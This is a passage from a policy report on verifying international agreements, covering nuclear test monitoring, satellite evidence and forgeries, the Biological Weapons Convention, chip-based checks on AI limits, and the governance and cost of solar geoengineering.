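The test-ban treaty's monitoring network detected all six of the nuclear tests that North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017. Attribution was simple because North Korea announced them. The United Nations Security Council responded with sanctions, which became severe in 2016 and 2017, but North Korea kept its weapons. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then buying North Korean ammunition, vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored those sanctions. The Council had become less able to respond to a test,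 even though the network could still detect one as well as before. The treaty provides for on-site inspections of suspicious events, but nobody can demand one until the treaty is in force.

### Who owns the satellites

UNEP and the IAEA depend on others for satellite images. The methane system uses satellites that belong to governments, companies and charities. Pollution Online's *Tanager 2 Launch To Scale Up Carbon Mapper's Methane Impact* (2026) describes one of the newest, which Planet Labs developed in a partnership led by Carbon Mapper and supported by philanthropists. It reached orbit in October. Charities have built such satellites faster than governments, but they can seldom afford spares. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American charity, lost contact with its $88 million MethaneSAT in June 2025, little more than a year after launch.

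The European Union offers the most dependable public alternative. It gives away its Sentinel satellite images, including the radar images that researchers used to find fishing boats, so a regional body is supplying evidence that any government can use. But the service had a gap after one of its two radar satellites failed in December 2021, because the replacement was not launched until three years later.

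Companies that sell satellite images are subject to the laws and policies of their home countries. In March 2025, during Ukraine's war with Russia, the American government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through a US government programme, to put pressure on the Ukrainian government. It soon restored access. An international inspectorate that bought its images from companies in one country could lose access in the same way, most likely when that country or one of its allies was the suspect. The inspectorate could reduce this risk by buying from companies in several countries and keeping its own archive. It would still need money for good images, and powerful members of the organisation could withhold funding.

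### Forged evidence

Open sources are useful to verifiers partly because no government controls them, but anyone can add forgeries to them. The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament, calls this "evidence poisoning". In disputes over nerve agents and alleged weapons research, one side already insists that the allegations are fake and the other that they are true. Convincing forgeries would make such disputes harder to settle.

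Forgers have misled governments without AI. Before the Iraq war, the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency compared them with other records and found that they were crude fakes. One bore the name of a minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. The agency's head reported this to the Security Council on March 7, 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion began.

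A forger with a language model would probably have got the minister right. Pictures are also becoming easier to fake. In 2021 Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, and colleagues used AI to create satellite images that made a district of Tacoma look like Seattle or Beijing. A government could use such a picture to invent a missile site or hide one. A forger could also publish hundreds of false articles and posts to bury a real clue in the IAEA's database, where an analyst may have only a few minutes a day to sort through them. Forgeries can help a guilty government even when they fool nobody, because a government exposed by a genuine image can claim that it is fake.

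One remedy is for the satellite's operator to attach a cryptographic signature to each image as soon as it arrives. Anyone can then check that nobody has altered the file since. But a dishonest operator could sign a fake image, and a real photograph of a decoy would also pass the check.

Comparing images from different owners helps more. To fake a building, a forger would have to add it to the images from every satellite that passed over, and to the archives from then on. UNEP's system has some of this protection, because the images behind its warnings are public and others can repeat the analysis. Comparison works less well for brief events, which only one satellite may have captured, and for leaked documents, which may have no second copy.

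Physical evidence is the best check on the most serious accusations. In 2018 Israel publicised documents that its agents had taken from an archive in Tehran, and named a warehouse where it believed Iran had stored nuclear material. The IAEA checked this claim by taking its own samples at the warehouse in 2019, and found particles of processed uranium that Iran never explained to the agency's satisfaction. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends samples to more than one laboratory and compares the results. Such checks take weeks or months, and inspectors usually need the consent of the state they are investigating.

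## Two tests under way: verifying the bioweapons ban and limits on AI

People who think technology makes cooperation easier predict that once there are good ways to check compliance, governments will sign agreements they used to refuse. Two efforts are now testing that prediction. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are deciding in Geneva whether to resume work on verifying compliance with the ban, and the United States has proposed using AI to help. Engineers are also designing ways to verify limits on AI, although most of those limits are still proposals.

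### Why the bioweapons ban has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but no organization is responsible for verifying that they comply. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can block an investigation. In 2022 Russia complained about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it to investigate.

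Negotiators spent six and a half years on a protocol that would have added checks to the bioweapons ban. *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen, 2001) describes how the talks ended. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text under which members would declare relevant facilities, receive visits and accept investigations. About fifty countries, nearly all of those taking part, were ready to finish the talks on the basis of his text. On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected both the text and the idea of a binding protocol.

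His main reason was the number of places where someone could make a biological weapon. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) reproduces the speech, in which he compared biology with chemistry. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them in a limited number of recognisable plants, and inspectors can visit every one. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and the list kept changing. Members could therefore declare only a sample of their sites, and inspectors could visit only some of those.

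Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites and declares 500 of them, and inspectors visit 10 of the 500 each year. If a secret weapons laboratory is equally likely to be at any of the 10,000 sites, inspectors have a 0.1% chance of visiting it in a given year. This is a serious objection to routine visits, but a less serious one to the protocol as a whole, which also provided for investigations of specific suspicions. Australia's delegation accepted that absolute verification was impossible and argued that the protocol would still make cheating harder.

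Mahley also worried that inspections would expose secrets. The United States had the most extensive declared germ-defence programme and the largest biotechnology industry in the world, so inspectors would have had more to see there than anywhere else. He thought they might infer a company's market size or production methods from an ordinary tour. Six weeks later *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb as part of their defensive research. Inspectors could have had trouble telling such work from a violation, and the government had good reason not to want them to see it.

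The remaining dispute was about trade. The Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, coordinates controls on germs and equipment that could be used in weapons. Some developing countries wanted a protocol to end such clubs, which they considered discriminatory. American officials said the draft would have damaged export controls, but Arms Control Today's *BWC Won't Harm Export Controls, GAO Says* (2003) reports that Congress's auditors disagreed.

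The other countries could have continued without the United States. According to Rissanen, they decided against it because a protocol that left out the largest biotechnology industry seemed pointless, and some diplomats expected China and Russia to stay out too. The countries friendliest to the protocol would then have been inspecting only one another.

### The American proposal

On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would take the lead in getting the ban on biological weapons enforced, and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that he spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and that no later document explained the system.

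The United States also sent no working paper to the convention's meetings that December, holding a lunchtime event on December 15 instead. UNODA's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" as the first discussion question. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested that AI could help members fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, detect attacks early and screen DNA orders. He turned to verification only in his last paragraph, calling for new thinking without mentioning AI. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how to make AI reliable enough for verification, the speakers did not answer.

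Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, thinks that critics who focus on the missing details overlook the political change. American governments had resisted verification for more than twenty years, and Russia, often an obstacle in these talks, called the proposal "brilliant". Fluegel suggests giving poorer members American AI tools for medical research and for their reports, which would help the convention and further the administration's goal of exporting American technology. Writing just before the December meetings, he warned that the opportunity was already fading. US actions at those meetings, and in Geneva during 2026, support the critics more than they support him.

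### What AI could add to the convention

Members are supposed to exchange reports each year on matters such as their high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes to start with these reports, which arrive in several languages and are often incomplete. The process would run as follows:

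1. Software translates each report and compares it with the country's earlier ones.
2. It looks for conflicts with public information, such as scientific papers, patents, purchases, trade records, budgets and health statistics.
3. It flags sudden changes, for instance a laboratory that begins to buy equipment for highly infectious germs or abruptly stops publishing.
4. An analyst reviews each flag. If no innocent explanation turns up, another member can ask the country about it, and the country has a fixed time to reply in writing.

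Missing publications can be a good clue to secret weapons work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, and correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. But laboratories also stop publishing when they lose a grant or sell their work to a company. Because violations are rare, most gaps flagged as suspicious would be false alarms, as in other kinds of monitoring.

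The data are also uneven. The convention's support office counted 113 reports from member countries in its 2025 annual report, 74 of them closed to the public. That leaves public reports from 39 countries, about a fifth of the membership. Software that used only these would put the most scrutiny on the countries that disclose the most. Members can read one another's restricted reports, so they could allow the software to process them too, but they would first have to agree on who runs it. Many would object to a system controlled by the United States or by one company.

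Investigators can learn more from outbreak data than from declarations, if they can get the data. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the government blamed contaminated meat. American scientists who visited in 1992 and 1993 found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Software could now compare the victims' addresses with weather records in minutes if it had both, but the scientists had to wait thirteen years for the addresses, until after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

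Even complete data might not settle whether a country had broken the ban. Under the general purpose criterion, the convention prohibits any germ or toxin in a type or quantity that has no peaceful justification. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that this keeps the ban up to date, since it covers agents that nobody has yet discovered. The criterion also makes a violation depend on purpose, because the same tank can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon. Software may show that a country has more tanks than its vaccine industry needs, but someone still has to find out why, from documents, witnesses or the government itself. Software also can't give inspectors the right to enter a building, which only the convention's members can grant.

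Supporters mostly accept these limits. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* argues for using AI in enforcement, but only with systems built for the purpose, open to audit and under constant human supervision. The Georgetown article suggests a voluntary one-year trial using public information and existing reports, judged by whether reports became more complete and how many questions members raised and resolved. Such a trial would be worth having because it would produce figures, as the United Nations methane warnings do. But the countries that volunteered would probably be the ones other members suspect least.

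### The negotiations in Geneva

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022 to prepare measures for their next review conference, in 2027. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, members had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5% of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The figure was 75% in February. The draft would create one body to advise on science and another to help members with peaceful biology. On verification, it would only set up another working group to discuss which measures might be possible.

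The main disputes have changed little since 2001.

| Subject | Positions in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal force | Some members say that only binding rules can work. Others would combine binding and voluntary measures. In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". |
| What to verify | The United States wants to concentrate on the ban on making and keeping weapons and the duty to destroy existing ones. Others would include more of the convention, in some cases the promise to share peaceful technology. |
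| Exports | Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell to them. Exporters want to keep the final decision. |
| Who decides | Some want the annual meeting of members to have real powers. Others would leave decisions to the review conference, held every five years. |

In an earlier paper to this working group, the United States said that success required effective measures, "including possibly legally-binding measures". Its questions in August suggest that it has become more reluctant to accept binding rules, although its president has since asked for a verification system.

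The agreement behind the 93.5% is also provisional. Delegations agree to each paragraph on the understanding that they will later accept the whole document, and if they don't, nothing binds them. On the first day of the August session, several objected to passages they had already accepted in informal talks. The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, asked what the point was of sending delegates to those talks.

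AI could have spared delegates a minor delay over whether "biannually" in a 2011 decision meant twice a year or every two years. They found the answer by comparing the six official language versions, of which only the English was ambiguous. AI might help small delegations more, since some countries had only one person available and could not follow every group when the chairman split the session into parallel groups. But a translation tool cannot settle whether a government should give up its control over exports.

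The group's last session opened on December 7 with a video message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who said the convention still has no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned in August that the whole process could implode without agreement. Some delegates have begun to ask whether to work through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons, so it could support investigations of attacks, but it does not ban making the weapons.

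Even after agreement in December, the 2027 conference would have to approve the new verification group, the group would have to make a proposal, and governments would have to accept it. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that new bodies will matter only if members give them money, expertise and political support.

### Counting chips and watching data centres

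A limit on AI would raise some of the same difficulties as the bioweapons ban, because the same computers can be used for permitted and forbidden purposes. But the most capable AI systems need large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects made by only a few companies, whereas biology has no comparable bottleneck apart from synthetic DNA. Most proposals for checking AI agreements therefore start with chips.

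**Counting chips.** Each country would declare how many advanced chips it has and where they are, and inspectors would compare the declarations with the records of chip makers and buyers. The count puts an upper limit on what the country can train. Suppose a data centre holds 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and are in productive use 40% of the time. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they can do

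10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once it has had this much training. A smaller centre would take longer to reach that amount. The count does not show whether the chips were used that month to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

**Power and satellite signs.** A leading chip of the 2023 generation draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. A site this large needs substations and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The research organisation Epoch AI already uses such pictures and building permits to estimate the capacity of large data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists further sources, including news reports,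 social media posts and the records of companies that supply other specialised parts. A state can collect much of this evidence without the other side's permission, but can learn only roughly how large a site is, not what calculations run there.

Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and ask to see other sites that had attracted suspicion. Between visits, cameras would monitor the chips and the checking equipment, much as they monitor nuclear material. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China each run its own verification effort, with access to the declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, so neither would have to trust an international agency's judgment. The arrangement might strengthen global rules, but other countries would depend on what the two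 chose to tell them.

The same draft also relies on people to report violations by their employers, and it discusses ways to protect them, including asylum. One of its precedents is a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union who had worked on advanced weapons and related technology.

**Devices on data-centre links.** To learn what the chips are doing, the parties would need equipment inside the data centre. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system that operators could add to existing buildings quickly. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Devices called network taps would record traffic on the cables. The operator would declare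 what work the machines did, and the parties would repeat parts of it to see whether they get the same result.

The parties would have to recalculate only a small part of the declared work. Suppose the work divides into 100,000 pieces, and 1% of the declarations are false. If the parties recalculate 300 pieces chosen at random, or 0.3% of the work, the chance that at least one of those pieces was falsely declared is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Different chips can give very slightly different answers to the same AI calculation, so the parties would need to agree beforehand on how close a match has to be.

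**Jointly trusted computers.** The repeated calculation involves the operator's secrets, including its models, so the parties must agree on which machine will run it. Under Cankaya's design, each side supplies a computer it trusts, and they compare the results under controlled conditions. If the results match, neither side has relied on the other's machine. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, prefer a data centre that both sides have examined down to its hardware and that releases only agreed results. They would combine it with special-purpose checking devices in the data centres under inspection. This system would take longer to build but could support more kinds of agreement, because the parties could use it for any calculation they agreed on.

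### Which agreements governments could check

Harack and colleagues deliberately make unfavourable assumptions when they assess several kinds of agreement. For example, they assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres, so the rules must cover small sites too, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for their most sensitive work.

| Agreement | Could states check it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
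|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the giver can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool money or equipment for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most agreements that states can already check involve giving something or working together, but those that would restrain a rival need technology that nobody has installed yet. Experts forecast that checks on data centres will be possible, but only if governments fund several years of work before they know whether they will sign anything. Governments did this for the nuclear test ban, but that treaty is still not in force, so they could also build good checks for AI and then decline to use them.

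*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that well-resourced states will try to defeat any checks. This is a sensible standard for an agreement between the United States and China, but it makes the system expensive. Countries that trust each other more, such as members of the European Union, could use simpler checks and start sooner.

### Choosing what to limit

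Even with better checks, governments would still have to decide what to limit. They might want to bar companies from training models above some level of ability, but ability has no agreed unit, and each available measure captures only part of it.

One possible yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

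(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, predicting each word was as uncertain as choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity has advantages for an agreement because a computer can calculate it for any text, and it can keep improving after models have reached full marks on an examination.

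But perplexity does not measure some kinds of progress. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks. This can make the model much better at writing software or planning an experiment while hardly changing how well it predicts ordinary text. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do, and a company close to the limit would have a strong reason to improve its model through reinforcement learning.

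Perplexity is also a poor measure of how AI compares with people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that people predicted text worse than even a small model of the time, which nobody would have called superhuman. Governments would have to base the limit on something else, such as the jobs a model can do, and then estimate the corresponding perplexity.

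They could limit computing instead, which is much easier to check. But the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, so a fixed limit would allow more and more capable models. Tests of dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen, come closest to what people fear, but the parties would have to agree on the tests and keep replacing them. A workable agreement would probably use a computing limit to decide which models need attention, and tests to find out what those models can do. Rivals could run the tests on a computer they both trust, so that neither had to hand over its model or reveal its test questions.

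### Weapons that choose their targets

Harack and colleagues are least hopeful about weapons. To find out whether a drone could attack without human approval, an inspector would have to examine its software, which might also reveal how to defeat the drone. Inspectors would also have to deal with many small, mobile machines, whereas a data centre stays in one place.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at United Nations meetings in Geneva since 2014. These weapons select and attack targets without further human decisions. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules on them.

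The great powers have found it easier to make statements of principle. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to check that people remain in control. The promise is believable mainly because each government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. But governments have an incentive to let drones attack without human approval, because such drones can react faster and keep working when the enemy jams their radio links.

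Rules for autonomous weapons may therefore have to begin as the Biological Weapons Convention did, with a ban or a duty that nobody can fully verify. The Soviet Union broke that convention on a huge scale. Even so, biological weapons never became widespread, and CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit. But the ban was easier to keep because most governments doubted the military value of germ weapons, whereas they have no such doubts about drones.

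## Solar geoengineering: what happens when one actor can change the climate for all

Solar geoengineering would change the weather in every country, including those that opposed it. Many writers fear that it is cheap enough for one state to do alone. Others reply that a state could not keep it up for long without other governments' consent.

### How particle injection would work

The best-studied method imitates volcanoes. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw sulphur into the stratosphere in 1991, and the resulting haze cooled the planet by roughly 0.5°C for nearly two years, according to The Debrief. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, describe how aircraft could do something similar:

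1. A plane carries about 25 tonnes of molten sulphur to a height of about 20 kilometres, far above ordinary airliners.
2. Equipment on board burns the sulphur, which produces twice its weight in sulphur dioxide, and releases the gas.
3. The gas turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which reflect a small part of the incoming sunlight.
4. Winds spread the droplets around the world. No rain falls at that height to wash them out, so they last for a year or two, and then planes have to replace them.

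The droplets would not remove any carbon dioxide, so if the flights stopped suddenly, most of the warming they had masked would return within a decade or two.

### Who could afford it

Smith and Wagner estimated the cost of a modest solar geoengineering programme that would halve the rate of warming. It would start with 8 planes making about 4,000 flights in the first year and grow to 95 planes making 60,000 flights in the fifteenth. By then it would be cooling the planet by about 0.3°C. The programme would cost an average of $2.25 billion a year, including the development of a new plane, because no existing one can carry the material high enough. For comparison, about 50 countries had military budgets of more than $3 billion.

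Stronger cooling would cost more, about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided, according to Smith's later paper, *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100*. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* compares programmes of different sizes.

| Programme | Cooling | Equipment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single planeload, as a stunt | None | A modified business jet | About $30 million |
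| Injection over the Arctic | 0.1°C | Modified airliners | Billions of dollars a year |
| Injection over the whole planet | 1°C | Hundreds of new high-altitude planes | Tens of billions of dollars a year |

These figures cover the planes and the sulphur but not the side effects. In *The social costs of solar radiation management*, Bronsther and Xu (2025) estimate the harm from side effects at between $0 and $809 billion a year, a wide range that mostly reflects how little is known.

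Money is also not the only requirement. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) identify ten states with the aerospace industry to build the planes needed to cool the planet by 1°C by 2050 without substantial help: the United States, China, Russia, India, Brazil, Canada, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. They argue that only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition. India's drug industry, for example, relies on Chinese ingredients, which China could cut off with little harm to itself.

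The figure of two states applies to a very large and fast programme, which Horton and colleagues do not consider sensible. More states could run a smaller one. Duffey, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Altitude High-Latitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Is Feasible With Existing Aircraft*, point out that the stratosphere is lower near the poles, where large existing jets can reach it. Injection there would be much less efficient and have more side effects for the same cooling, but it could start sooner, and the risk of a state acting alone might be greater.

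### The free driver

Countries free ride on each other's emissions cuts. A country that spends $10 billion on cuts might prevent $40 billion of damage worldwide but only $2 billion at home. Each country therefore has a reason to let others pay, and the world cuts too little.

Solar geoengineering is cheap enough that one state that believes it is in danger could afford to cool the whole planet. Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, calls this a "free driver" problem, the reverse of the free-rider problem. The country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone, and the world may be cooled too much.

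An example with two imaginary countries shows how. Hotland would like the planet to be 1°C cooler, and Coldland would like it 0.2°C cooler. Each loses $100 billion a year multiplied by the square of the gap, in degrees, between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets. Cooling costs $18 billion a year per degree, and Hotland pays. If *x* is the amount of cooling, Hotland's yearly loss in billions of dollars is

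100(1 − x)² + 18x

This is smallest when *x* is 0.91, so Hotland chooses that.

| | Cooling | Hotland's loss | Coldland's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0°C | 100.0 | 4.0 | 104.0 |
| Hotland decides alone | 0.91°C | 17.2 | 50.4 | 67.6 |
| Lowest total loss | 0.555°C | 29.8 | 12.6 | 42.4 |

Coldland cannot offset the cooling by contributing less, because it already contributes nothing, but it could pay Hotland to stop at 0.555°C. Hotland would lose $12.6 billion and Coldland would gain $37.8 billion, so any yearly payment between those amounts would leave both better off. Hotland's unilateral choice also produces a lower total loss than inaction does, though this does not compensate Coldland for its own loss.

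Weitzman proposes requiring a supermajority vote for more cooling. Suppose that slightly too much cooling hurts a country three times as much as slightly too little. If 75 of 100 countries want another step and each gains 1 point from it, while the other 25 each lose 3 points, the gains and losses cancel out. The step is therefore worth taking only if more than three-quarters of countries want it. Governments could use this rule to choose how much to cool, but it would bind a state that can act alone only if that state agreed to it.

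### Why acting alone may be hard

Joshua Horton argued in 2011 that unilateral geoengineering was largely a myth. One country's programme would work as planned only if other countries did not run conflicting ones, so even a powerful state would have reason to coordinate. The programme would also have to continue for decades, which would give opponents plenty of time to impose sanctions or put pressure on the countries that provided airbases. Smith and Wagner's plan uses bases at four latitudes, from 30° north to 30° south, and no country spans that range. A state could fly all the missions from one island near the equator, but this would roughly double the number of planes and the cost.

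A state also could not secretly use solar geoengineering to change the climate. *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs* (Smith, Alberola and colleagues, 2026) concludes that outsiders would notice a programme long before it affected their climate. Satellites that already track sulphur from individual sources would pick up the plumes, and people would see the planes. Only small experiments with negligible effects at the surface could stay hidden.

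Opponents might also warm the planet back up, for example by releasing a powerful greenhouse gas. Andy Parker, Horton and David Keith examined such "counter-geoengineering" in 2018. The threat might deter a free driver, but it might also start a contest. If Coldland could warm the planet at $18 billion per degree, it would keep pushing the net cooling down to 0.29°C, and Hotland would keep pushing it back up to 0.91°C, until one ran out of money or equipment. The LSE, a London university, describes a game in which countries can first sign a treaty and then choose their interventions. Adding counter-geoengineering to the game leads to "arms race or abstinence", depending on how closely the countries agree about the best temperature.

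Horton and colleagues support their view of the superpowers with three Cold War cases. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted research in Antarctica, and it went ahead. Both came to oppose nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which eventually stopped. They disagreed about Project West Ford, an American plan to put a belt of hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The Soviet Union threatened to destroy the belt by orbiting needles in the opposite direction, but the United States launched the needles anyway in 1963, and communications satellites soon made them obsolete.

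The test ban supports them less than they suggest. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, 17 years after the superpowers agreed to stop. American technical help seems to have been important in persuading both to move their tests underground. A medium-sized power determined to cool the planet might likewise continue for many years.

On balance, the argument implies that a rogue billionaire or small state is very unlikely to control the world's temperature. But a programme would need consent only from countries able to obstruct it. If the United States and China agreed on a programme, Horton and colleagues think any attempt to stop it would be futile. Bangladesh or Chad could object but not block it. This is closer to the view that power moves to a few than to the view that states in general lose control.

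### Rules with gaps

No treaty was written for this technology, and those that come nearest leave most of it unregulated.

| Rule | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental modification convention, 1977 | Bans hostile use of techniques that change the environment, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe | Peaceful use |
| Decision under the biodiversity convention, 2010, reaffirmed in 2024 | Asks members to avoid geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, apart from small studies, until there is an adequate scientific basis | The decision is not binding, and the United States never joined the convention |
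| Amendment to the London Protocol on marine dumping, 2013 | Would regulate geoengineering that puts material into the sea | Too few members have accepted it to bring it into force, and it does not cover particles released in the air |

The 1977 convention followed American attempts to flood North Vietnamese supply routes by seeding clouds. Schiff notes in *SAI governance* that fewer than half of the United Nations' members have signed it. A government that cooled the planet to protect its own people could also say it had no hostile purpose.

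States have a general duty to prevent serious environmental harm to one another, but CFG, a European think tank, considers this duty mainly procedural. It is also hard to enforce, because a country would have to prove the harm or the risk of it.

Governments have twice tried and failed to start work on geoengineering at the United Nations Environment Assembly. In 2019 Switzerland and several other countries asked for an assessment of geoengineering and how to govern it. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed the text, and its sponsors withdrew it. In 2024 Switzerland proposed a group of experts on solar geoengineering. African countries, supported by Fiji, Vanuatu and others, feared that such a group would make the technology seem legitimate, and wanted the Assembly to move towards non-use instead. Switzerland again withdrew its proposal. Governments could not agree on how to study geoengineering,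 even though neither proposal would have authorised or banned it.

In 2023, African environment ministers called for a global mechanism to ensure that solar geoengineering is not used. Their position fits poorly with the simplest version of the free-driver theory, under which hot, vulnerable countries should want the most cooling. A government may want a cooler climate but distrust whoever would control the geoengineering. It may also fear that rich countries would use geoengineering as an excuse to keep emitting.

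### Companies and rivals move in

Private companies have already acted without an agreement. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, began releasing small amounts of sulphur dioxide from balloons in 2022, and Mexico announced a ban on such experiments after learning of releases on its territory. The releases had no meaningful effect on the climate.

Stardust, a company based in Israel, is developing solid particles to replace sulphur. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that it wants governments as customers. In *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026), three Stardust researchers and the Columbia law professor Matthew Waxman propose making the origin of such particles traceable to help states coordinate. This could be useful because inspectors could compare the particles they collected with those a state had declared.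 But the company would profit from a rule that favoured particles like its own, and a state that wanted to hide its role could use ordinary sulphur. Smith and Wagner thought that commercial profit must have no influence on decisions about deployment.

Research has also become more open. In 2025 Britain's research agency ARIA chose projects for a programme on cooling the climate, now worth £56.8 million, while Florida made it a crime to release substances to alter the weather or sunlight. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on climate intervention. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reported that they were still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, sees states and companies increasingly seeking a strategic advantage, and Kelkar (2026), in *Weather sovereignty*,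 reports that Washington and Beijing have begun to treat changes to the atmosphere as a matter of national security. That would make it harder to reach the agreement between superpowers that Horton and colleagues consider so important.

### What AI adds

There is little evidence that AI changes this balance. AI does not build high-altitude planes or make sulphur cheaper to lift, and the main methods for detecting a release do not depend on it. Smith and colleagues rely on existing satellites and sightings of aircraft. Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues (2026) used simulated data in *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding* to test whether a proposed satellite could measure very weak injections. AI software could search satellite images and flight records faster, but a programme of thousands of flights a year would be easy to notice without it.

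AI's clearest contribution is faster climate modelling. Besides helping to plan injections, emulators could help to establish what an injection had done to the weather. Suppose that a severe drought has a 5% chance of occurring in any year without injections and an 8% chance with them. The share of the risk that comes from the injections is

1 − 5/8 = 37.5%

Estimating the difference between the two chances takes many simulated years. With 100 years of each kind, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, larger than the 3-point difference itself. With 10,000 years of each, it falls to about 0.35 points. An emulator could make 10,000 years practical, but it would reproduce the errors of the climate model it was trained on, which more runs would not remove.

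### Whether better attribution would calm disputes

Knowing who has released particles should mostly calm disputes. Governments already blame one another for bad weather without good evidence. In 2018 an Iranian general accused Israel of stealing Iran's clouds, and an official of Iran's meteorological service said this was impossible. Such accusations would be easier to dismiss if satellites showed that nobody had released particles.

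Knowing which damage an injection caused would probably give governments grounds for a dispute. In *Are we at risk from rogue geoengineering?* (2013), the World Economic Forum expected almost any change in weather patterns to create winners and losers, but recognised that causes would be hard to establish. At present, a state that cools the planet can use this uncertainty to deny responsibility. A finding of 37.5% would make denial harder without settling what the state owed. The victims could demand compensation for more than a third of the damage, and the state could reply that its programme had prevented worse droughts elsewhere. If an emulator trained on a different climate model showed the chance of drought falling from 5% to 4%, each side would cite the result that supported its case.

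Governments may also pay little attention to the science. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes two studies in which politics, strategic competition and sovereignty tended to drive negotiations over climate intervention, and participants often overlooked scientific experts. ARIA still sees independent evidence and stronger monitoring as possible starting points for cooperation.

There is no binding ban on solar geoengineering that attribution could help enforce, as there is for the gas CFC-11. Better attribution would therefore probably produce more claims than settlements, unless governments agreed beforehand on which models to use, how much certainty to require and who would pay. Agreement would be easiest before the first injection, when no government would know whose harvests would fail.

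## Whether AI in information technology helps or harms the ability to govern

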